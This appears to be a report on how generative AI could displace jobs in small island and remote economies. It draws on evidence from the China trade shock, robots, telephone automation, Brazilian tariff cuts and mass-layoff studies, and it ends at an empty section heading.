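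Government offices are often among the largest employers in small places, because even a tiny country needs a treasury, a customs service and a land registry. Government spending as a share of GDP in small island developing states is typically about 8% above the world average, according to Malifa and colleagues. Clerks who issue permits, keep records and process benefits are in the most exposed occupational group in the ILO's index. Teachers are exposed too, though much of their work requires being in the classroom.

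A government doesn't have to cut staff just because AI could do their work. A land registry has no competitors, and voters on a small island often know the clerks. Public jobs may be at risk later, if other industries shrink and tax revenue falls. Even without layoffs, school-leavers would lose their usual way into a job if ministries and banks stopped recruiting junior clerks. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that office work makes up a disproportionate share of the good jobs in poorer countries, and that it helped women into employment in countries that are now rich.

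Tourism is safer. AI can answer booking enquiries, set room prices, write advertisements and translate, and the OECD counts interpreters and translators as highly exposed. It cannot clean rooms, cook or take visitors out to a reef. Mauritius received 1.3 million tourists in 2023, more than twice the number of people in its labour force, and most of the work of looking after them is physical or face to face. Head offices and booking companies, which do more of the exposed work, are often elsewhere. Falling demand may be the bigger danger, because office workers in London or New York who lose their jobs are unlikely to holiday in Mauritius.

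Fishing and farming have little direct exposure to generative AI. The OECD expects only 7% of agricultural workers in the EU to become highly exposed. By this measure, much of the outside income of a fishing economy such as Shetland looks safe. Fish processing looks safe too, since the OECD lists slaughterers and meat packers, who do similar work, among the occupations with no exposed tasks, even after allowing for better software. Robots and other earlier forms of automation are the greater threat to these workers, putting more than a third of manufacturing jobs at high risk in the European countries the OECD studied.

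### Poor connections protect some jobs but not the most exposed

Even where AI could do the work, people need an internet connection to use it. Ramlal puts the cost of broadband in the Caribbean at more than 5% of income per head, against a target of 2%. Malifa and colleagues describe poor infrastructure as a significant hurdle for Pacific islands. Among 441.8 million jobs that AI could make more productive, Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 66.9 million are held by workers with no internet access. Shop assistants, for instance, could use AI to manage stock. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau are, a country the United Nations groups with small island states.

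Gmyrek and colleagues find that clerks and similar workers, whose jobs AI could replace, are mostly online already, even in low-income countries. This is almost certain for export work such as call centres, because serving American customers requires a reliable connection. Developing countries could therefore lose jobs to AI before they see much benefit from it. An outer island with poor internet avoids these losses only because it never had those jobs.

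Other barriers to adoption also protect jobs at local firms more than export jobs. In Malta, 13.2% of companies used at least one AI technology in 2023, and 83% of those had more than 50 employees. Companies that had not adopted AI cited a lack of expertise, high costs and incompatible systems. These obstacles might delay adoption for years at a family hotel or a village accountant, although AI may still reach them through updates to software they already use. They do little to protect a call centre that serves a bank in New York, because the bank decides whether a person or a program answers its customers.

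Country data suggest that AI adoption follows income and office work. Murugan and colleagues found that a country with an exposure score 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot per working-age person. But once they allowed for income and the share of white-collar jobs, the score explained almost nothing more. Poorer islands may therefore adopt AI slowly at home while their foreign clients adopt it quickly.

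A similar problem affects the claim that standard scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries. Skills surveys in 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work and use computers less than people with the same job title in rich countries. After Gmyrek and colleagues corrected for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the ranking. The correction makes sense for a municipal clerk who spends the day stamping paper forms, but less so for someone handling insurance claims for a British company, who probably does much the same work as a clerk in Britain.

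### Why an average hides dependence on one export

Murugan and colleagues name India and the Philippines as countries that AI in call centres could disrupt badly. Yet India scores 0.217 and the Philippines 0.252, well below the United States. Many people in both countries farm, drive or sell things in person, and the low scores for those jobs pull the average down. A country can therefore have a low score even if the industry that brings in much of its foreign income is among the most exposed.

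Two places with the same average exposure to AI can lose different shares of their jobs. On one hypothetical island, 10% of workers are in call centres with an exposure score of 0.60 and everyone else has a score of 0.20, so the average is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24. On another, everyone works in farming, hotels or shops, and every job scores 0.24. If AI replaces half of the call-centre staff, the first island loses 5% of its jobs and the second loses none. The first island also loses outside income that supported other local jobs.

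Weighting each industry by the outside income it earns, rather than by its number of workers, would show the difference. If call centres earn half of the first island's outside income and industries scoring 0.20 earn the rest, the island's score rises to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40. The second island's score stays at 0.24. This measure would be particularly useful for small places, because large countries are more likely to have other exports that can make up for losing one.

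The occupational data are also coarse. Murugan and colleagues had employment figures for only 40 broad groups and gave each group the simple average of the scores within it. In the international classification, call-centre clerks share a group with hotel receptionists and bank tellers. That group therefore gets the same score on an island where most of its workers are in call centres as on one where most are at hotel desks.

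A high average can also be misleading. A small territory with a large civil service would score high because of its clerks, even if its government had no intention of replacing them. Employment by industry, the source of outside income and who the employer is are better indicators of the risk of job losses than the national score.

National scores also leave out money that people send home from abroad. Remittances are worth more than 20% of GDP in Samoa and about 50% in Tonga, which Malifa and colleagues call the most remittance-dependent country in the world. Murugan and colleagues adjusted their scores by including the exposure of the countries where the money is earned. This raised the scores of 18 of the 19 countries that receive more than 10% of GDP in remittances. Tajikistan, which relies heavily on workers in Russia, rose from 0.222 to 0.300. The method assigns migrants the average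 exposure of the country they work in, so it would overstate Tonga's risk if most Tongans abroad picked fruit or worked in care homes, and understate it if they worked in offices.

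## How long regions took to recover from import competition and automation

No small economy has yet been through a full AI shock, so evidence on how long the effects last has to come from earlier shocks whose aftermath researchers have studied. The best documented is the China shock.

### The China shock in American commuting zones

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. The zones that made the goods China began to export had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Their residents also drew more in unemployment, disability, retirement and health benefits. Import competition accounted for a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. Economists had expected little local damage. If workers can easily change industry or move, furniture imports slightly lower the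 pay of less educated workers everywhere, and a furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, ends up no worse off than a service worker with similar skills in Houston.

Chinese imports were still surging when those data ended, so nobody could tell whether the damage would fade. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the analysis to 2019. The surge had levelled off by about 2010. China supplied 23.4% of American manufacturing imports that year and 23.6% in 2018. Exposed places had nine years to recover. The paper estimated the effect of the shock on 722 zones for 2001–2002, then 2001–2003, and so on up to 2001–2019. If exposed places were recovering, the estimated loss would shrink as the period got longer.

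The loss of manufacturing jobs kept growing until about 2015 and had barely shrunk by 2019. For each percentage-point rise in import penetration (the share of the American market supplied by China, averaged over a zone's industries), a zone had lost 1.79 manufacturing jobs per 100 working-age residents by 2019. Import penetration rose by 0.89 points per decade in the average zone, so the average loss was about 1.6 jobs per 100 residents (1.79 × 0.89). Total employment fell by almost as much, 1.74 jobs per 100 residents for each point, so other industries replaced almost none of the lost jobs. In household surveys, which count employed people rather than jobs, total employment fell by only about three-quarters as much as manufacturing employment.

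Between 2000 and 2019, income per head also rose by about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government transfers went up, but mainly through Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for people who are retired or too disabled to work. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly rose in response.

Critics have mostly disputed what these findings say about the country as a whole. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the persistence study, asked how much of the national decline in manufacturing the shock explains, but added that her doubts did not affect the findings on badly hit communities. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that readers have wrongly taken the research as a measure of the total effect of trade with China. This is the same missing intercept problem, but it matters less here because identifying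 vulnerable places requires local comparisons.

Exposed zones differed in how well they recovered. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In 2000, 43% of Hickory's working-age residents had a manufacturing job and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh. Autor and colleagues therefore split the country's zones by their share of graduates. In the less educated group, each point of import penetration removed 1.7 manufacturing jobs per 100 residents but lowered the employment rate by 2.5 points, so other local jobs disappeared too. The working-age population did not shrink. In the more educated group, the employment rate eventually rose, partly because many people left. Each point of import penetration reduced that group's working-age population by about 9%.

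A second split, by industrial specialisation, is the closest these data come to testing the effect of small size. Because big cities have varied economies, the less specialised group consisted of 103 mostly large zones with about half of the population, while the other half lived in 619 smaller, more specialised zones. The job losses fell mainly on the smaller zones. Their working-age population also fell by more, but not by enough to protect the employment rate. This gives the thin-market view some support, but the difference between the two groups was usually too imprecise to rule out chance, and the split cannot separate the effect of being small from that of being specialised.

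Other American shocks also left long-lasting damage. Employment in coal mining fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In 2006, 26 years after the decline began, the zones that had depended most on coal still had lower employment rates than similar zones without it. Their population hardly responded for the first two decades and fell only slightly after that. The harm from the Great Recession of 2007–2009 was more reversible. By 2019, employment rates in the hardest-hit zones had recovered about half of their losses. These zones had been growing unusually fast before the crash, perhaps because of an unsustainable construction boom, so their old employment rates may be the wrong standard for recovery.

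### The jobs came back, but mostly for other people

The number of jobs in a place does not show who holds them. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers in 43 mainland states from 2000 to 2019 by linking payroll records to census and tax data. They compare a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone, and give all job figures per 100 working-age people who lived in the zone in 2000.

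By 2010 such a zone had lost 0.8 manufacturing jobs, and by 2019 it had lost 1.4, or about one in seven. Other industries had added only 0.5 jobs by 2010, but 3.5 by 2019. The exposed zone ended the period with 2.1 more jobs than an average one, and all of that gain came after 2010. Yet its employment rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the average zone's in 2010 and still about one point lower in 2019.

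A zone can gain jobs while its employment rate falls if its working-age population grows. Suppose a zone had 100,000 working-age residents in 2000 and 75,000 of them had jobs. If it then gained 2,100 jobs while its employment rate fell from 75% to 74%, its working-age population must have grown to 77,100 ÷ 0.74, or about 104,200. That increase of about 4% is within the 3–5% growth that the researchers found.

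The payroll records show where the extra workers came from.

| Source of change in an exposed zone, 2000–2019 | Jobs per 100 initial working-age residents |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who later started work there | +1.68 |
| Adults without a recorded job in 2000 who started work there | +1.04 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
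| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −0.58 |
| Retirement at 65 and rounding | about +0.1 |
| Total | +2.11 |

The table leaves out workers who changed industry within the zone, because each move takes a job from one sector and adds it to another. These moves account for only 14% of the decline in manufacturing and 6% of the growth elsewhere. More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from factories hiring fewer young people.

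Young Hispanic Americans and immigrants, many of them women or graduates, filled most of the new jobs. More than half of the growth was in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. Of the net gain in jobs, 62% was in the bottom third of the earnings scale and only 6% in the top third.

In 2010, the employment rate of people who already worked in manufacturing in 2000 was about one percentage point lower than that of manufacturing workers in an average zone. Most of the gap had closed by 2019, although the study's summary calls the fall permanent. By then, out of every 100 of these workers who were still of working age, 1.2 fewer had a manufacturing job in the same zone, 1.6 fewer worked in another zone and 2.5 more worked in another industry in the same zone, a net shortfall of about 0.3 jobs.

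The more lasting damage was to the kind of work they did. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earnings became less likely to reach the top third, and this was true even of middle earners who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone. Those who had started in the top third nearly caught up. The original workforce lost most clearly in pay and prospects, and the lowest earners lost the most.

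Economists were surprised that so few people left, since older research on American states had suggested that people move out after a local slump. Family ties, a lack of money, cheaper housing and trouble in the places they might have moved to could all explain why people stayed.

Autor and colleagues also offer a possible reason why a place that sells less to the outside world can still add jobs. When manufacturing workers retire, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money, which pays for more nurses and carers, whose children need teachers. The researchers have not tested this idea and suggest it for further study. If it is right, part of the recovery depended on the national budget, much as transfers support jobs in the Western Isles.

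Both long-run studies found lower employment rates in exposed places, but their population results differ. The 2021 study found a small and uncertain fall in the working-age population, while the 2025 study found growth. The 2021 study also adjusted for each zone's initial share of immigrants, graduates and non-white workers, which the 2025 study did not. Some of the growth that the 2025 study attributes to the shock might therefore have happened anyway in places that were already attracting immigrants. The 2025 study still found growth after allowing for earlier population trends, though the estimate was smaller. This makes the rebound in jobs less certain than the slow progress of the original workers. The 2025 study's estimate of the employment rate is also imprecise by 2019, though the 2021 study's is not.

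### Western Europe and Canada

Barreto and colleagues applied the same method to regions in other rich countries. They measured exposure to imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe between 2000 and 2007, and tracked the effects until 2018. The figures below again refer to a region whose exposure was one standard deviation above its country's average.

| | Manufacturing jobs per 100 initial working-age residents | Other jobs | All jobs | Gains first outweighed losses |
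|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | 2013 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | From the start |
| Nine Western European countries, including Germany | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 2015 |
| Canada | −0.4 | No offsetting gain | Still down | Not by 2018 |

One standard deviation is a bigger shock in some countries than in others, so the table compares outcomes in relatively exposed regions, not the effects of equal shocks. Recovery took about a decade in most of these countries. Canada had the smallest loss of manufacturing jobs but did not recover, so a mild shock does not guarantee a quick recovery.

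Germany recovered quickly because Chinese goods there mainly replaced imports from other low-wage countries, and German machinery makers sold more to China as it industrialised. Taking exports into account, trade created more manufacturing jobs in Germany than it destroyed. Few remote places have the advantage of selling specialised machines to the country they compete with.

In Western Europe, as in the United States, exposed regions adjusted mostly through people starting or stopping work. Moves into other local industries explain 12% of manufacturing's decline in Western Europe, and moves between regions explain 13%, compared with 14% and 15% in the United States. The new European jobs were mostly in public services, such as health and education, and business services, such as finance and computing. Many of the people who took them had come from Central and Eastern Europe after governments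 lifted the last limits on their right to work, in the early 2010s.

When a manufacturing industry shrank, the cuts fell mostly on its smaller, less productive, lower-paying firms, and larger, more productive firms kept a bigger share of the work. This raises average productivity and probably helps a region that has both kinds of firm, but it could hurt an island whose only plant is small.

Barreto and colleagues also cite OECD research on restructuring in six countries between 1975 and 2023. More than half of the places studied either withstood the pressure or recovered within a decade. Places with universities, a broad range of services and a younger population did better. Many small and remote places are short of all three, so the majority that withstood the pressure or recovered may not include many of them.

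### Brazil's losses grew over two decades

Brazil cut its import tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak, 2017) compares formal jobs, meaning those registered with the government, over 20 years in regions whose industries lost a lot of tariff protection and regions whose industries lost little.

The gap between the two groups of regions widened, whereas textbook models predict that it would narrow. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. Autor and colleagues note that the effects on employment were also larger than those of the China shock in the United States.

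Dix-Carneiro and Kovak explain the slow decline through investment. A firm that has already paid for a building and machines will keep using them for years, even if it would not buy them again. As the equipment wears out, the firm shrinks or closes. Each closure leaves the remaining firms with fewer of the benefits of being near other businesses, so the decline can continue long after the shock ends. A call centre in rented offices has little equipment to wear out, so it may close much faster than a Brazilian factory did. The loss of trained staff and suppliers could still discourage other firms for years.

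The later paper *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (2019) also covers people without formal jobs. In the first decade, more people in the hard-hit regions were out of work. By the end of the second, many had found informal work, without a registered contract or the protection that comes with one. This resembles how St Lucians get by on several small sources of income. The finding suggests that employment rates in poorer island economies may recover even when good jobs do not. In that case, a government that looked only at unemployment would think the problem had passed.

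### Robots in the United States and Germany

Unlike import competition, automation usually leaves the factory open with fewer workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) studied the spread of industrial robots in American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, using a shift-share measure based on how many robots each industry had adopted. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

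Each additional robot removed about six jobs in the zone where it was installed but only about 3.3 in the country as a whole, because cheaper goods benefited buyers elsewhere. This supports the thin-market argument that the gains from automation tend to arise outside the places that automate.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) is a similar study of Germany from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment there too, but new service jobs made up for the loss, so total employment in exposed regions did not fall. Most existing factory workers kept their jobs, often moving to other tasks in the same plant. The job losses fell mainly on young people, because factories hired fewer of them, and some chose university over vocational training.

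The difference probably has to do with how German employers treat their staff. To explain why digital technology did less harm to routine workers in Germany than elsewhere, Barreto and colleagues point to vocational training, promotion and transfers within firms, and negotiation between employers and workers. An employer that has trained a worker for years has good reason to find them another job within the firm. But Germany also had strong exports and growing service industries in this period, and comparing two countries cannot show how much each factor contributed.

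This kind of protection works only if the employer survives and has other work to offer. A bank that automates its customer service can retrain some clerks to handle complaints or sell mortgages, but an outsourcing firm that answers the bank's phones may have no other work for its staff once the contract ends.

### When the telephone exchanges became automatic

Telephone operators are a closer match for today's office workers. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network. It converted cities at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), could compare young women in cities that had already switched with young women in cities that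 still used operators.

Most telephone operators' jobs in a city disappeared once the exchange became automatic. But the young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. Other office work, such as secretarial jobs, and lower-paid service work, such as restaurant jobs, grew enough to employ these women. Some of these kinds of jobs had barely existed before.

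The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-tree records to follow the same women from one census to the next. Ten years after the change, former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. A city's employment figures for young women would have looked normal throughout, because the women who had lost their jobs had aged out of that group.

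Robots in Germany mostly hurt new workers and spared existing ones, while automatic telephone exchanges mostly hurt existing operators and spared newcomers. This is probably because German factories found new tasks for their staff and AT&T mostly did not. School-leavers can choose a different trade before they have trained for one, but a woman with ten years at a switchboard had skills that few other employers wanted.

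The good result for later cohorts may not carry over to a call centre on an island. Telephone operators mostly served callers in their own city, so few of their jobs were tradable. Offices were also multiplying in American cities at the time, so a young woman who could no longer become an operator could learn to type instead. An island with one large office employer may have no other office jobs.

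### Islands without a large country behind them

Nearly all of these studies compare regions within one large country. *Places versus people* leaves out Alaska and Hawaii, and the 2021 study covers only the continental United States. The OECD analysis includes small countries such as Denmark and Norway, but it pools their regions with those of larger ones, and both countries belong to a common European labour market. Weighting by population or employment also gives remote areas little influence on the results.

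The regions in these studies could also draw on the budget of a larger country, unlike an independent island state such as Barbados. No study described here shows how quickly a place recovers if its government support shrinks along with its economy.

Newcomers also accounted for much of the American job recovery. Without the people who started work there after 2000, an exposed zone would have ended 2019 with about 0.6 fewer jobs per 100 initial residents than an average one, instead of 2.1 more. Young adults and immigrants already in the country could move to those zones freely. An independent island can admit foreign workers, but it has to attract them with jobs, and its own school-leavers are often the most likely to emigrate. Such an island could lose its manufacturing or call-centre jobs as Hickory lost its factory jobs, but without Hickory's later growth in hospitals, schools and shops.

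An island with its own currency could have an advantage over Hickory, which could not devalue the dollar to make its furniture cheaper. Letting the currency fall makes the island's hotels and call centres cheaper for foreign customers but raises the price of imported food and fuel. This option is limited for some small states because they use a larger country's currency or fix their own to the dollar. Comparisons between regions that share a currency cannot show whether devaluation would have shortened the ten years or more that most exposed regions needed to recover.

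## Whether displaced workers lose more in small labour markets

Researchers need records of individual workers, rather than regional figures, to tell whether a laid-off clerk does worse on an island than in a city. Most study plant closures and mass layoffs, because good and bad workers alike lose their jobs when a plant closes. Their results suggest that people in small or thinly populated places lose more, but that a worker's age and type of job matter more than the place.

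### Fewer vacancies that fit

If one vacancy in 200 suits a payroll clerk, a city with 10,000 new vacancies a month has 50 suitable ones, while an island with 100 has one every two months. The city also has more payroll clerks looking for work, so each clerk's chance of getting any one of those jobs may be lower. But a larger market improves the quality of matches. An employer who needs experience of pension payrolls is more likely to find a clerk who has it when many employers and jobseekers are searching at once. Economists call this a thick-market effect. A small market also takes longer to absorb a mass layoff. If the island's bank lays off 20 payroll clerks in one week, they have one suitable vacancy every two months between them, and the last would wait more than three years.

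If this theory is right, displaced workers in dense areas should more often find work in their old occupation. *Thick-Market Effects and Churning in the Labor Market* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) found this pattern in American surveys of displaced workers. The effect is modest. Manning and Aguirre report it as a 3.3% lower probability of changing occupation after a plant closure for each 2.7-fold increase in density, so the probability would be about 6% lower in an area seven times as dense. Younger workers changed occupation more often in dense areas, perhaps because they are still trying out occupations and a city has more of them to try.

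A densely populated place can still have few employers, as Malta does. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, test the effect of size more directly. They followed people who lost their jobs when a firm closed, and defined a worker's market as one industry in one commuting zone. Larger markets improved jobseekers' outcomes, especially in industries whose specialised skills are hard to use elsewhere. This suggests that being on a small island would hurt a displaced fund accountant more than a displaced call-centre agent, who could use the same skills at a hotel desk.

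The mix of local jobs matters as well as their number. Macaluso (2025), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, measures how much the skills used in a worker's last job differ from those used in other local jobs. A simplified version of the calculation is:

skill remoteness = the sum, over all other local jobs, of (the job's share of local employment × its difference in skills from the lost job)

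Suppose a clerk's skills differ by 0.2 from those of other office jobs and by 0.8 from those of non-office jobs. Her remoteness is the average of these differences, weighted by each group's share of local jobs. In a city where half the jobs are in offices, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. On an island where a fifth are, it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Macaluso calculated remoteness for each combination of occupation and city. Workers whose last job had above-median remoteness earned over $10,000 less in the four years after a layoff than those whose last job was below the median. They were also more likely to change occupation or move away, and less likely to find a job that used similar skills. These are associations, and people in unusual jobs may differ in other ways. The measure could also understate the risk from AI, because it counts other clerical jobs as options for a laid-off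 clerical worker, even though the same software may be removing those jobs too.

### Fewer employers competing for workers

A small labour market usually has few employers for any given skill, and each can pay less when workers have nowhere else to go. Economists often measure this concentration by summing the squares of the employers' shares of jobs. If three employers on an island have 60%, 30% and 10% of the clerical jobs, the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. In a city with 50 equal employers it is 0.02. If the island's largest employer closes, the other two have 75% and 25% of the remaining jobs, and the index rises to 0.63. The displaced clerks then have even fewer employers competing to hire them.

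A small labour market could make displaced workers' losses larger or smaller. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) divide pay into what the worker could earn elsewhere and the worker's share of the extra value the job creates. Where employers have long held pay down, that share is small, so the worker has little of it to lose. But if a foreign bank's call centre pays well above any other employer on an island, staff who are laid off lose the whole difference even if they find other work the next day. The paper's Swedish data can't show which effect is larger, because its concentration index measures concentration across industries, not employers.

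### Damage to other local firms

A closure can also make other employers less willing to hire just when displaced workers need them, because firms become less productive as the cluster around them shrinks. Gathmann and colleagues, who studied the German mass layoffs, write this agglomeration effect as:

local productivity = (local employment)^λ

Four years after a layoff, other firms making tradable goods had lost 3.5% of their jobs, and the whole tradable sector, including the plant, had lost 7.4%. To estimate λ, they divide the first figure by the second and multiply by 0.47, an assumed share of fixed capital in production. The result is 0.22, which means that a 1% fall in employment lowers productivity by about 0.22%. If the same figure held on an island that lost 10% of its jobs, productivity there would fall by 2.3%, compared with 0.02% in a city that lost 0.1%.

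That is a long way to extrapolate from the German evidence. The plants in the study's 62 layoffs had 8,123 workers on average, almost as many as the full-time-equivalent jobs in all of Shetland. But the pattern of losses supports the theory. Other firms began to shrink only a year after the layoff, which a general local slump would not explain. Firms in the same broad industry lost 5% of their jobs within four years, and firms in other tradable industries lost 2.4%. After ten years the districts had 6.5% fewer jobs than similar districts without a layoff. Neighbouring districts showed no effect, so on an island the damage would fall on every employer that workers could reach.

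The district's workers fared better than the district itself. Four years after the layoff, people who had been working there, including the laid-off staff, were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than people in the comparison districts. Workers over 50 accounted for most of this gap and were 3.4 points less likely to have a job. Younger people largely avoided the loss by finding work in other districts, which is harder from an island. The laid-off workers were almost 40 points less likely to be in work, although many were over 50 and had early-retirement packages.

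Other studies have found that neighbouring firms help offset job losses. *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (vom Berge and Schmillen, 2023) used the exact addresses of German employers and found that local spillovers softened the effect of layoffs. *Regional employment and productivity effects from mass lay-offs* (Braakmann and Vermeulen, 2023) cites work by Jofre-Monseny and colleagues on 45 plant closures in Spain, where other local plants in the same industry created 0.3 to 0.4 jobs for each one lost. In those cases the surviving firms could take on the skilled workers, but if an island's only call centre closes, there is no similar firm nearby to hire them.

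It is also unclear whether rural regions suffer more from a layoff. Braakmann and Vermeulen studied layoffs in seven European countries and found that regional employment fell by 2–6%, with stronger effects in urban and intermediate regions than in rural ones. An earlier version of their study, published by the OECD as *How do mass lay‑offs affect regional economies?*, had found the opposite.

### Cheap housing, informal work and social ties

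Small places may also have advantages that reduce the harm of job loss. Someone who owns a cheap house outright can live on less and wait longer for a suitable job, although a cheap house is often hard to sell.

Informal work can replace part of a lost wage, as it did for many people in Brazil after the tariff cuts. Payroll records such as the Swedish data leave out this income because they cover what employers pay their staff. A similar study of St Lucia would therefore overstate the losses of people who went back to upholstering furniture for cash.

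Social ties also help displaced workers. On a small island, an employer probably knows an applicant's work or knows somebody who does, and relatives may look after children or lend money. But a single closure can hit much of a worker's network at once. If a couple and two of their cousins all work at a call centre that closes, none of them can tell the others about openings elsewhere, and none has a wage to lend from.

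### Place compared with age, schooling and industry

Athey and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much place matters compared with other factors. They studied about 180,000 Swedes who lost their jobs in some 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. All were aged 24 to 60 and had worked for their employer for at least three years. They were each matched with three similar people whose workplaces stayed open. The comparison includes people who earned nothing after the closure. Displaced workers earned 24% less than their matches in the year after the closure and still earned 8% less ten years later.

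The hardest-hit tenth of workers lost 46% in the first year, and the least affected tenth lost 5.9%. To find out who was in each group, the researchers used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers by whichever characteristic best separates large losses from small ones, then averages the results of 2,000 sets of splits. The method predicted each worker's loss without using data from that worker's own closure. To rank local labour markets, the researchers predicted the average loss if every worker had faced each market's conditions. They ranked industries in a similar way, and ranked workers by their own characteristics and those of the jobs they lost. The table shows what people in the worst and best quarters of each ranking lost.

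| First-year loss of earnings | Worst quarter | Best quarter | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by worker and job | 37.4% | 10.0% | 27.4 |
| Ranked by industry | 32.3% | 16.9% | 15.4 |
| Ranked by place | 29.6% | 17.1% | 12.5 |
| By place, most vulnerable workers only | 42.4% | 30.2% | 12.2 |
| By place, middling workers only | 25.7% | 17.2% | 8.5 |
| By place, least vulnerable workers only | 13.7% | 8.6% | 5.1 |

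Location affects displaced workers' losses less than half as much as the characteristics of the worker and the job do. It matters most for people who would struggle anywhere. For the least vulnerable workers, the estimated difference in losses between places is too imprecise to rule out chance. For example, a young lawyer might lose little wherever the firm closed, while an older clerk with little schooling would lose a lot in Stockholm and more in a small northern town.

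The worst places were about a seventh as densely populated as the best, with higher unemployment (10.4% against 6.3%) and more than twice the share of jobs in manufacturing. The 12.5-point gap therefore reflects all three differences, and the effect of low density alone is probably smaller.

On the OECD's exposure estimates, displaced rural workers would have to lose a little over one and a half times as much as urban ones to outweigh rural areas' lower exposure to AI. In Sweden, losses among similar workers were 1.4 to 1.6 times as large in the worst places as in the best. That is close to the break-even ratio, but it compares extremes, and the average rural worker probably faces a smaller penalty. The effect of small labour markets in Sweden therefore looks too weak to outweigh low exposure. It could still be strong enough in a remote place that depends on call centres, where exposure is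 not low.

Age and schooling both have large effects. Young graduates lost less than 10% of their earnings, while older people who had not finished upper secondary school lost more than 40%. Losses also varied widely among people of the same age and schooling. The worst-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling. Much of the variation among people of the same age and schooling was related to industry and location.

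Athey and colleagues also tested how well a government could pick out the people who would lose most using only one or two facts about them. In the data set aside for the test, the average loss was 22%. The oldest quarter of workers lost 33%, as did manufacturing workers chosen at random. Choosing people from the most thinly populated places worked slightly less well than choosing manufacturing workers. The quarter of workers picked by the full model lost 40%. The best simple rule combined age with how routine the job was, and did not use location.

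Taxes and benefits offset 71% of the first-year loss for the hardest-hit tenth of workers, compared with about half for less affected workers. This protection shrank over the period because Sweden left its benefit caps and floors unchanged while wages rose. A worker in a small state with little unemployment insurance would bear much more of the same loss.

### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre's index applies findings like these to AI. It covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of American workers, and scores each occupation on four things:

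- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles.
- **Transferable skills:** how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Density:** how many workers there are per square mile in the metropolitan areas where people in the occupation tend to work.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

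The four measures use different units, so the researchers convert each into standard deviations above or below the average and then take the mean of the four. An occupation might be at −0.8 for savings, −0.4 for skills, −0.2 for density and −0.6 for age, which gives a mean of −0.5. The final score is the percentage of American workers in occupations with a lower mean. Secretaries and administrative assistants outside law, medicine and executive offices score 14, and web and digital interface designers score 100.

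Manning and Aguirre then compare these scores with the AI exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. There are 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, of whom 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce in the sample, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. Manning and colleagues estimate that 86% of these 6.1 million are women. The largest groups are general office clerks, with 2.5 million workers, and secretaries and administrative assistants, with 1.7 million.

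The index weights its components equally for simplicity. The Swedish results suggest that age should count for more than density, and that routine work, which the main version leaves out, should be included. Manning and Aguirre tried other weights and measures, including routine work, and still found that the vulnerable workers were mostly in clerical jobs.

They calculated the share of jobs in the vulnerable occupations in 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and found an average of 3.9%. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. A university or state government needs many secretaries and records clerks, and in a small town it may be the main employer, so these jobs make up a large share of the total. Big cities have more such workers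 but also many more jobs of other kinds.

The shares differ little between places, with nine in ten of the areas between 3.1% and 5.2%. The map excludes rural areas. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it misses most of what makes a small labour market hard for individual workers.

The evidence behind the index comes mostly from localised layoffs, which may be a poor guide if AI affects many clerical occupations at once. Manning and Aguirre give the example of child care, which seems a safe option for displaced clerks because AI can do little of the work. If many of them moved into it at the same time, the prospects of people in child care would change too.

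## What happened to isolated places that lost their main industry

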